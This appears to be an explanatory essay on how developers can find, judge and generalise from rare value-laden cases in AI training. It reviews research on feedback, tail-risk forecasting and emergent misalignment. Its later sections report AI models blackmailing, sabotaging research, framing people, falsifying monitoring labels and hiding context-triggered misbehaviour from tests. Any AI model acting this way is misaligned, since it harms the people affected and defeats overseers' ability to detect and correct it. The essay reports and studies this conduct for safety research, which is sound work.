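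The formulas are sound for honest judges, but the paper's judges are honest in only one of its two worlds. The paper assumes that a label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + *e* in one world and ½ − *e* in the other. Suppose that in the first world the assistant ought to report the disconnected alarm, and 60% of labels favour reporting it. In the second world it ought to keep the secret, but only 40% of labels favour keeping it, so 60% again favour reporting. Each label names an action, so the two worlds produce the same labels in the same proportions.

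No number of such labels would let the learner tell the worlds apart, and a flag would only help collect more labels with the same 60–40 split. The proof relies on a difference in how often the judges are right, which the learner never sees. So in the situation the paper describes, the problem is worse than the theorem implies, and the paper's remedy doesn't work.

The correction matters because rare feedback is easily confused with systematically wrong feedback. If feedback is rare but honest, the cost of collecting enough is finite and anyone can calculate it. Collecting more doesn't help if the feedback is systematically wrong, because it makes the AI more confident in the mistake. If 60% of judges think the assistant should protect the technician's secret because they don't know what gas can do, 230 labels will produce the wrong answer at least 99% of the time. The developers need a different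 source of evidence, such as 15 judgements from gas engineers who are right 90% of the time, or records of what happened after earlier alarms failed. They also need some reason to suspect that the usual judges are wrong.

### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

Developers don't have to wait for rare cases if they can invent them, but some invented cases teach the assistant far more than others. Suppose the assistant might have learned either to keep every secret or to keep secrets unless somebody could get hurt. Both rules give the same answer about job searches and surprise parties, so even a million labels on ordinary secrets can't distinguish between them, but a few labels on the gas alarm case can. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues illustrate this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill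 several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. If one of the tracks is nearly always empty in training, people who want to minimize deaths and people who refuse to cause one will nearly always give the same labels.

Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment behaves. It then uses this model to construct imaginary behaviour and asks a person to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of reward models trains on the answers, and the cycle repeats before the AI acts for real. The software constructs four kinds of query:

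- behaviour on which the reward models disagree most
- behaviour they score highest, which exposes mistakes that a policy would exploit
- behaviour they score lowest, to check that they have understood what is unsafe
- behaviour as different as possible from anything a person has already judged

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal, where it had almost no chance of encountering the trap, and the researchers then started it in the opposite corner. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. With methods that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment, the reward model identified none of the unsafe positions and the agent failed 75% of the time.

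Simulated users answered all the questions. How realistic the queries should be varied by task. In the map task, the method worked only when its queries could include positions the agent couldn't have reached in training, but in a car-racing game it did best when every query was physically possible.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform so that the software could learn to simulate it. Contractors then spent ten hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. Training the agent this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls to learn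 to stay on. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened when contractors slipped while exploring. However, the ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three.

People spent 94% of their time on material for the simulator and 6% on judgements. A chatbot developer can avoid much of that simulator work, because a pretrained language model can already write a plausible conversation about a gas alarm, or a hundred variations on it. That makes invented cases much more practical for assistants than for robots.

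ReQueST can still ask only about situations that its model of the world can generate. Reddy and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, with only 5 to 9 in the training environment and 0 to 4 in the final test. It did well, but they had trained its image generator on all ten digits. In a real application, situations missing from the training environment might be missing from the generator too. The person answering must also recognise danger on sight. Rahtz and colleagues doubt that people will always be able to, because future systems might interfere with their own rewards in ways people can't detect.

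### Searching for failures and forecasting them

Developers can also use adversarial testing, in which people or other AI models search for inputs that make the system fail. This greatly raises the share of useful cases, as Saunders and colleagues recommended. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if they look in the wrong place. For example, a tester who spends weeks tricking the assistant into revealing salaries may never think to tell it about an alarm.

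Jones and colleagues propose using a small test to estimate how bad the worst cases will be in a much larger deployment. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows a specified bad behaviour, rather than waiting for a failure. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts in a regular way. If *p* is the probability for the riskiest one prompt in *n*, then −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

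For example, suppose that *p* is one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100, and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by two thirds. Two more increases give 4.1, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should produce the bad behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A developer could learn this from 1,000 prompts without ever seeing the behaviour.

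The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, with another AI model writing the requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. They also used forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model would write the more effective attacks for the same money. These forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

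Forecasting takes very little human time, since software measures the probabilities. Developers can use it to choose which prompts people should judge, and the highest-scoring ones are natural choices, but it doesn't provide the right answer to any of them. Somebody also has to specify the bad behaviour beforehand. A forecast for "reveals a colleague's secret" wouldn't cover cases where an assistant keeps a secret it should have passed on.

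The extrapolation also fails when the test set lacks a whole kind of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts labelled "toxic", and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper explains that if a model's behaviour on common inputs is barely related to its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast one from the other.

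Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large imitation of deployment, and train the model until the small test predicts the worst results in the large set. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts would contain no such attack 87% of the time. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made the worst leaks far less likely. However, the training data included the attacks, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested new examples only of the kinds they had trained on, so developers must already have found a kind of failure before they can make it predictable.

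Other methods make rare failures easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweighting them to estimate how often the original would give the same answers. With 500 samples, this method can estimate harm that occurs about once in 10,000 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would probably contain none. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating real deployment to estimate how common behaviours are is less informative for rarer behaviours. The paper's own method only requires being able to query a model. In tests on twelve models, it found prompts that made the models use extreme amounts of computing, and estimated how often such prompts would occur in a given population. In both papers,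 too, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

### Retraining on neglected cases

Sometimes the rare cases are already in the data, and developers only need to give them more attention. Malihe Alikhani and colleagues describe one way to do this in a Brookings Institution report updated in October 2025. They sort the data into groups of similar cases, and a helper model scores the AI's answers to find those that are probably wrong. A larger language model helps label these cases, and the AI trains on them.

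In one study, a small language model wrote replies to abusive posts about different groups of people. Posts about people of colour were scarce in the data, and the model made errors on 52% of them after training on randomly selected examples. Training on the same number of examples chosen by the new method reduced that to 30% and raised accuracy across all groups from 65.0% to 75.8%. The improvement was much smaller in a second study, about household dangers such as a knife at the edge of a table, where the method used just 200 images and raised a safety score from 79.95 to 82.03 out of 100.

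An AI model did much of the labelling, so the experiments don't show how much human work this takes. They do show that the choice of examples can matter a lot when the number is fixed. The improvement may be larger than in studies of active querying on ordinary prompts because random selection had left one group badly neglected. But the method can only rebalance groups already in the data. The helper model also needs a score for the behaviour the developers want, and a score for politeness would not identify a dangerous promise to stay silent. Alikhani and colleagues say that developers would not know in advance exactly what to look for.

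### Cases that nobody has imagined

Looking for unfamiliar situations is the most promising way to find cases nobody has thought of, because it doesn't require a description of the danger. ReQueST does this by constructing behaviour unlike anything a person has judged. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a system already in use could similarly hold back any action that seemed to lead to an unfamiliar situation and send it to a person to judge later. They add that the system's detector for such situations must never miss a new kind of disaster.

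That condition is hard to meet even in a video game. The corner of the screen where Road Runner waited for the Coyote looked different from everywhere else, and the classifier still failed to block the death. The danger in the gas alarm case would be harder to notice, because the technician's message reads like many other requests to keep something quiet and is dangerous only because undetected gas can kill. The detector might be triggered more readily by unusual wording than by a deadly fact stated in ordinary words.

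Holding back can also be the wrong response. Delaying a move in Pong does no harm if the game can pause. But while the assistant waited for a reviewer to answer its question, the firm's gas supply would stay on, and the assistant would be keeping silent, just as the technician had asked.

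## How much more does an explanation teach than a choice between two answers?

Once developers have found or invented a case like the disconnected gas alarm, they must decide what to ask the person who judges it. She can just pick the better of two replies, or also explain what is wrong with the worse one. She has to read and think about the case either way, so explaining may take little extra effort. How much more the explanation teaches depends on how the assistant can use it.

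### What one choice conveys

Turing's limit of one bit per signal assumes a teacher who is always right. Real labels convey less. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each rater finds it with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

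q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726

which makes *q* about 0.84. If either answer was equally likely to be the right one beforehand, a label carries

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

bits, or about 0.36. Ten perfect answers could pick out one of a thousand ways to handle confidences, but at this rate it would take at least 28 real ones. If each took seven minutes, a rater would convey about three bits an hour.

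The assumptions that labellers err independently and that all comparisons are equally hard are only roughly true. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with the researchers equally often. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers to 77%, compared with the 78% expected if errors were independent. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, which works out at 0.23 and 0.49 bits per comparison.

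When the researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Many of their disagreements were probably oversights that one person could point out to another, which is encouraging for explanations. Disagreements about confidences may go deeper, because if two people want different things from the assistant, there is no single right answer for *q* to measure.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. Asking how strongly someone prefers a reply therefore helps identify the more reliable labels, and takes almost no extra time.

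### Why a long explanation may teach little

Fifty words of English take a few hundred bits to store, even after compression, but most of those bits record the wording. An assistant would learn the same thing from "Don't mention her job search" as from "Keep quiet about her looking for work elsewhere." It also can't learn more than it was missing, however long the explanation is, and it learns nothing from a remark it can't interpret.

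In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) therefore measure feedback by what it lets the learner rule out. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and, after each attempt, discards those that the feedback contradicts. In their main example, the learner has to find a solution of L steps, each with S possible versions, only one of which is correct. The last column compares the difficulty for five steps with ten versions each.

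| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows in proportion to | 5 steps, 10 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

The table understates the value of choices between answers. Someone comparing two partly correct solutions can often tell which got further, and an all-or-nothing verdict can't show that. The guarantees that Xu and colleagues prove also require that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the feedback doesn't mislead it on average, and that the truth is among the hypotheses it started with.

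### Five kinds of rich feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes feedback that evaluates behaviour, such as a comparison, from feedback that instructs, such as a correction. Rich feedback can evaluate or instruct. The examples below concern a reply that hints to the manager about the employee's job search.

| Kind | Example | How it becomes a training signal |
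|---|---|---|
| Ratings on several qualities | Politeness 5 out of 5, discretion 1 out of 5 | A reward model learns to predict each rating, and developers decide how much each counts |
| Marked passage | A highlight on the sentence containing the hint | Training penalises that sentence, or a model rewrites it |
| Correction | The same reply without the hint | The policy imitates the corrected reply, or learns to prefer it to the original |
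| Explanation | "This gives away that she may leave" | A model rewrites or re-scores the reply in the light of the explanation |
| General rule | "Keep secrets unless someone could get hurt" | A model uses the rule to score many replies |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses several types of feedback as constraints on the reward *r*. A rating sets *r* for one piece of behaviour to a particular number. A comparison preferring A to B requires r(A) ≥ r(B), and a correction requires *r* to be at least as high for the corrected behaviour as for the original. A description assigns a reward to every situation and action with certain features, so one description can cover many cases.

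More detailed questions are useful only if people can answer them. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers and also recorded details such as whether an answer gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement, but the reward model trained only on the rankings. The researchers had also asked whether answers were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers.

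Two projects from 2023 anticipated much of the current work. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues trained models on labels that marked errors within sentences. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers to follow written feedback, then trained it on the rewrites.

### What more detail costs in human time

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* provides the best comparison for nearly equal human time. Its raters compared two long answers about a document, such as a news story or a restaurant review. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds on average. When raters also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, such as repetition or a factual error, the average rose only 9%, to 455 seconds. They probably spent most of the time reading both answers and forming an opinion.

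Raters marked an average of 4.7 passages they disliked per answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had written the answers then revised these passages one at a time, guided by the raters' reasons. The answers before and after each revision formed a training comparison, and they differ mainly in the fault that the rater pointed out. Two separately written answers differ in dozens of ways, and a rater's choice between them doesn't show which differences mattered.

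Four human judges then compared the trained models on 40 new prompts. The model trained on ordinary choices had an Elo score of 1465, and the one trained on revisions scored 1634. That gap means people would prefer the second model's answer about 73% of the time. The revision model had more training pairs, but this explains little of the gap, because a version limited to 277 pairs, the same number as the choice model, scored 1620. But the study was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. It also used questions about documents, where a fault is often a matter of fact or style.

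Asking people to answer in their own words adds relatively more time when the judgement itself is quick. In *ProCompNav* (2026), 20 people helped a navigation system work out which object they wanted it to find. Their median response time was 2.69 seconds for two-answer questions and 9.25 seconds for open-ended ones. All 20 preferred the two-answer questions, and 89% of their open-ended replies in Korean were three words or shorter. Judgements about confidences are already slow, so asking for reasons should add relatively little time, though getting people to write more than three words may still take some effort.

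### Teaching a reward model to give reasons

Written feedback can also improve the reward model. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A reward model about as capable as the policy scored most attempts. Periodically, an expert wrote a detailed assessment of some recent attempts and gave each a score, and the reward model was trained to reproduce the whole assessment.

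They compared this with having the expert score every attempt. For the stories, their method achieved the full improvement with a third as many expert assessments, and about 80% of it with a twentieth as many. For the research plans, it achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many. When the reward model for stories was trained on the expert's scores without the written reasons, the policy started exploiting the reward model's errors sooner.

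General rules were a poor substitute for many worked examples, at least for a reward model weaker than the expert. Ye and Benton also had the expert turn its assessments into a written scoring guide, which they gave to the reward model as instructions. The guide achieved at most about 35% of the possible improvement on either task. For the research plans, it did no better than the reward model's original instructions.

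The "expert" was a more capable AI model, Claude Opus, so the savings are in the number of assessments, not in human hours. An AI model takes very little time to write a long report, but a person might need many times longer to write one than to give a score. The experiment also compares reports to numerical scores, which can carry more information than a choice between two answers.

### Learning from the user's next message

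Chatbot users already write a great deal of feedback unprompted, when they complain about a reply or ask for changes. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on these messages without labels or a reward model. A model can often see what was wrong with its reply once it has read the user's response. The method trains it to reply as if it had read that response beforehand:

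1. The software takes the conversation so far, the model's reply and the user's next message.
2. It calculates the probability that the model gives to each word of the reply, based on the conversation and the earlier words of the reply. (In practice, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)
3. It adds the user's next message to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as a guide. It then recalculates the probability of each word in the same reply. The model doesn't have to write a new one.
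4. For each word, it computes A = log (probability with the message / probability without it).
5. Training makes words with a positive A more likely, and words with a negative A less likely, when the model has not seen the message.

Suppose the model drafts an email that begins with "Hey", and the user asks for a more formal tone. If this request lowers the model's probability of writing "Hey" from 0.20 to 0.02, A is ln(0.02/0.20), or −2.3, and training makes the word much less likely in similar emails. If the probability of the recipient's name goes from 0.50 to 0.51, A is only 0.02, and training barely changes how likely the name is. One short message thus produces a separate signal for every word. On average, the updates reduce the KL divergence between the model's ordinary behaviour and its behaviour after reading the message.

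The researchers used about 14,000 real conversations, with about 50,000 user responses, from a collection that its compilers had filtered for signs of feedback. Older OpenAI models had written the AI replies. The table gives scores on three standard tests before and after training. The tests cover general answer quality (AlpacaEval 2.0), following precise instructions (IFEval), and difficult mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2).

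| Model | Answer quality | Instructions | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained on examples | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained on comparisons | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small, but they required no extra human work. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the older models' replies reduced its score for answer quality to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those replies. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on answer quality and following instructions, but by less, and its score for mathematics and coding fell slightly to 13.4.

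Many messages have nothing to do with the previous reply. For instance, a user may ask "What is 27*4?" after the model drafts an email. Knowing that question hardly changes the probability of any word in the email, so A stays close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern in the examples they inspected, although a change of subject sometimes produced slightly positive values of A, as if the user had been mildly satisfied.

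They also tested whether a model could adapt to one user. Another AI model played someone who liked brief, casual explanations for beginners. After 50 exchanges, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model soon adapted. The simulated user commented only on style.

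### How messages can mislead

Real users give less clear feedback than simulated ones. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to check whether users' first responses were relevant, specific and possible to act on, and identified a problem. Responses from simulated users passed all the checks in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. The difference was almost as large when the researchers compared similar tasks. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably make learning from explanations look easier than it is.

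A model can learn too broad a lesson from even a clear message. Li and colleagues divide each message into parts and sort them by how widely they should apply. Any good answer would have needed to get the facts right, so correcting a factual error should change the model's usual behaviour. Asking for a kitchen analogy expresses a preference that suits some occasions, and asking for an unrelated poem should change nothing. In one set of real conversations, only about a fifth of the parts should have changed the model's usual behaviour.

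Their system trains the main model on the general corrections, using a version of the method from Kleine Buening and colleagues. A second component learns to detect when an occasional preference applies but the reply doesn't yet satisfy it. On a test with simulated feedback, the system raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while learning from whole messages raised it only to 49.6. The second component also had to learn when to leave a reply alone. When the researchers trained the second component of another model only on replies that needed changing, that model's score for following instructions fell from 69.7 to 57.6. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with values, by treating one employee's "you can tell my manager" as permission to tell every manager everything.

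Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints could make training worse. They had a stronger model write new replies to requests that had drawn complaints. It saw either the request and the complaint or the request alone. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the replies. Including the complaint improved scores in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but lowered them in all four on a test of longer and more complex requests. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 with the complaint and 51.7 without it. One explanation they offer is that the complex requests already stated clearly what the user wanted, while training on complaints had taught the models to look for unstated wishes.

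How the software uses a message matters, and the evidence is mixed. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that using people's feedback together with their long-term conversation history improved results on reasoning and other tasks. However, its training data was fixed in advance, and it predicts larger gains from a model that keeps learning while people use it.

Learning from users' messages has a more basic problem when the lesson concerns someone other than the user. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward of the user who is writing. If the assistant hints that the employee may be leaving, the manager may well thank it, and training would then reinforce the hint. The employee never sees the conversation, so she can't complain. The technician would be just as grateful if the assistant kept quiet about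 the gas alarm. Liu and colleagues found real cases of users praising a model for going along with harmful requests. Users can also teach a model to flatter them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant messages from malicious ones. They suggest adding principles to the note that accompanies the user's message, to guide how the model interprets feedback. That might protect the employee, but only if the model already understands why her secret matters.

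### Explaining moral choices

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports the closest experiment to teaching values through explanation. The paper points out that a choice between two options leaves its reason unclear. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but a standard preference model treats Brown's coming first in the alphabet as an equally plausible reason.

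Their system uses a language model to suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these into a short list of considerations. For moral dilemmas it used ten. One was privacy, which ranged from comfort with public exposure to keeping personal matters private. After each choice, the system shows the person in plain words what it has inferred about their preferences. The person can confirm or remove each inference or, in another version, change its strength. The system uses both the choices and these edits to predict what the person will choose next.

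In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, restricting the model to these considerations improved its predictions of new choices, and people's edits could improve the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their preferences. Correcting a stated inference is easier than writing an explanation, and it lets people fix a misreading before the system acts on it. If the assistant told a rater "You think secrets should always be kept", she could correct it before a case like the gas alarm exposed the mistake. But the system only predicted individual people's choices and did not train an assistant to act on them.

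None of these experiments tested rich feedback on rare, value-laden cases. Researchers could test this directly by having two groups of people spend the same number of hours on cases like the gas alarm. One group would choose between replies, and the other would also explain its choices. The researchers would then compare the assistants trained on each group's feedback on new secrets, some of them dangerous. So far, the evidence for explanations comes from long answers about documents, stories, research plans and everyday chatbot use.

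The results so far suggest that explanations should work best when the model can already interpret them. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude this about their own method, and smaller or less thoroughly trained models gained less from it or got worse at some tasks. A model trained on thousands of accounts of gas explosions probably needs no explanation beyond "Someone could be killed." "Don't go behind people's backs unless you have to" is much harder to apply, because people disagree about when they have to.

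## Do lessons from a few cases carry over to new ones?

Feedback on a rare case is worth the effort only if it changes what the assistant does in cases nobody has shown it. The estimate of four person-years for judging a thousand kinds of rare situation assumes that a lesson about one disconnected gas alarm also covers smoke detectors, machine guards and cases where a technician mentions the problem as a joke. If people had to teach a hundred variants of each kind separately, the work would take 400 person-years.

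A correction doesn't show how far it should extend. Suppose the assistant promises to keep the technician's secret, and a reviewer replaces its reply with one that gets the disconnected alarm reported. The assistant could learn to break a confidence when someone might get hurt, or to tell management whenever an employee admits to breaking a rule. Both lessons fit the correction, but they conflict in other cases. If an employee confides that she leaves early on Fridays for chemotherapy, against company rules, only the second lesson would lead the assistant to report her. If the manager disconnected the alarm himself, telling management wouldn't protect the staff, but an assistant that had learned the first lesson would warn them.

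### How far a little training can spread

In 2023, a project called LIMA tested how few examples a language model needs after pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters, which means they trained it further, using only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and no reinforcement learning. In 43% of comparisons, human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better. The examples mostly taught the model to answer helpfully in a consistent style, so the result is little evidence about teaching values.

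Stronger evidence that narrow training can change a model's values comes from training on examples of bad behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

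Other groups have reproduced the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) repeated the experiment with risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in three model families, including in a model with only half a billion parameters.

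The change inside the model can also be very small. In that work, a single "rank-1 adapter" was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter leaves the original weights *W* of one part of the network alone and adds a correction to them:

W′ = W + baᵀ

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers. The adapter measures how strongly the input matches the pattern *a*, then pushes the output in the direction *b* by that amount. If this part of the network has 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, the adapter adds 10,000 adjustable numbers to the existing 25 million.

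The effects of good training may spread in the same way. Owain Evans, who works on emergent misalignment, raised the possibility of a matching "emergent alignment" in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides some evidence for it. They had AI agents design training against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement generalised.

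If a lesson about code can change what a model says about history and medicine, a few corrections, good or bad, might affect much more than the cases that prompted them. For example, reviewers who didn't understand gas safety might approve of the assistant protecting the technician, and the assistant might then learn to help staff hide other dangers.

### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

A model trained to misbehave on one topic can learn to misbehave on that topic alone, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that the general lesson, to misbehave on any topic, is more stable and more efficient. This may be because the narrow lesson requires a model to learn both the bad behaviour and when to use it, while the general lesson requires only the behaviour.

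Another explanation is the persona account of training, in which later training selects a character for the assistant. Examples of sabotaged code are then evidence that the character is malicious, and a malicious character also gives bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people. It argues that researchers should study the effect as ordinary generalisation, by measuring how similarly the model represents the training examples and the new situations before it is fine-tuned.

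The two explanations are compatible, but if similarity determines where a lesson spreads, as the second suggests, developers could estimate its reach before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this. Misalignment spread unevenly across their test questions, and the original model's internal activity on each question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it.

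Nobody can yet reliably predict how lessons from a few cases will carry over to new ones. Experts surveyed before one of the first results was published failed to predict emergent misalignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls its cause an open question. It also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual test overstates the problem by counting several kinds of answer that don't show a broad change. Under that test, even a small model trained on harmless real-world data appeared misaligned. The exact percentages therefore deserve less trust than the basic finding, which many groups have reproduced.

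### Lessons that depend on the setting

A model can also learn a lesson that it applies only in certain settings, which makes the lesson hard to notice. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

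The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. But when it was told to format its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%.

Later training on good examples did not fully solve the problem. The researchers first trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models then passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the coding tasks. An assistant that had learned a bad habit from filling in maintenance forms might therefore behave well in every conversation a reviewer tried, but return to the habit the next time it filled in a form.

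The stated purpose of an example also affects what a model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, developers take training examples of bad behaviour and add an instruction that asks for that behaviour. The model can then treat the behaviour as obedience to an unusual request. Anthropic describes a model that did not learn to cheat when it was trained on examples of cheating on programming tests, with prompts that requested the cheating.

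Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prevented misalignment on general questions, but some prompts still triggered it. The instruction added during training could bring the bad behaviour back, as could harmless instructions with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. So a reason attached to an example can limit how far the lesson spreads, though the model may partly learn to respond to the reason's wording.

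### Teaching reasons instead of verdicts

Anthropic hopes that explaining its reasons to a model will help good lessons carry over to new cases. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), training is more likely to produce good values if the company thoroughly explains its intentions and the reasons behind them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

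*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help. It put Claude in fictional situations where it could serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations, and selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these helped only slightly. They then generated replies with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and act transparently, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these replies worked much better. The assistant also resisted temptation in them, but was more likely to discuss its values and obligations.

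They also tried a quite different kind of example, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice and the assistant itself faces no temptation. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| It resists and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
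| More examples with such discussion | About 85 million | About 1% |
| It advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence for teaching reasons, because the assistant makes an acceptable choice in every example in both datasets. The results were similar when each dataset had exactly 8,000 examples. The result for advice is harder to interpret. In the last step of preparing those examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, which may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

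Claude wrote the examples, so the experiment doesn't measure human effort. But a small team could write that much by hand. The 3 million tokens are roughly 2.3 million words, which would take one person writing 500 words an hour a little over two years of full-time work.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training a model on situations like the tests can make misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on situations like the tests.

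In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that good results on known tests don't rule out misconduct elsewhere. In July 2026, two months after their report, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

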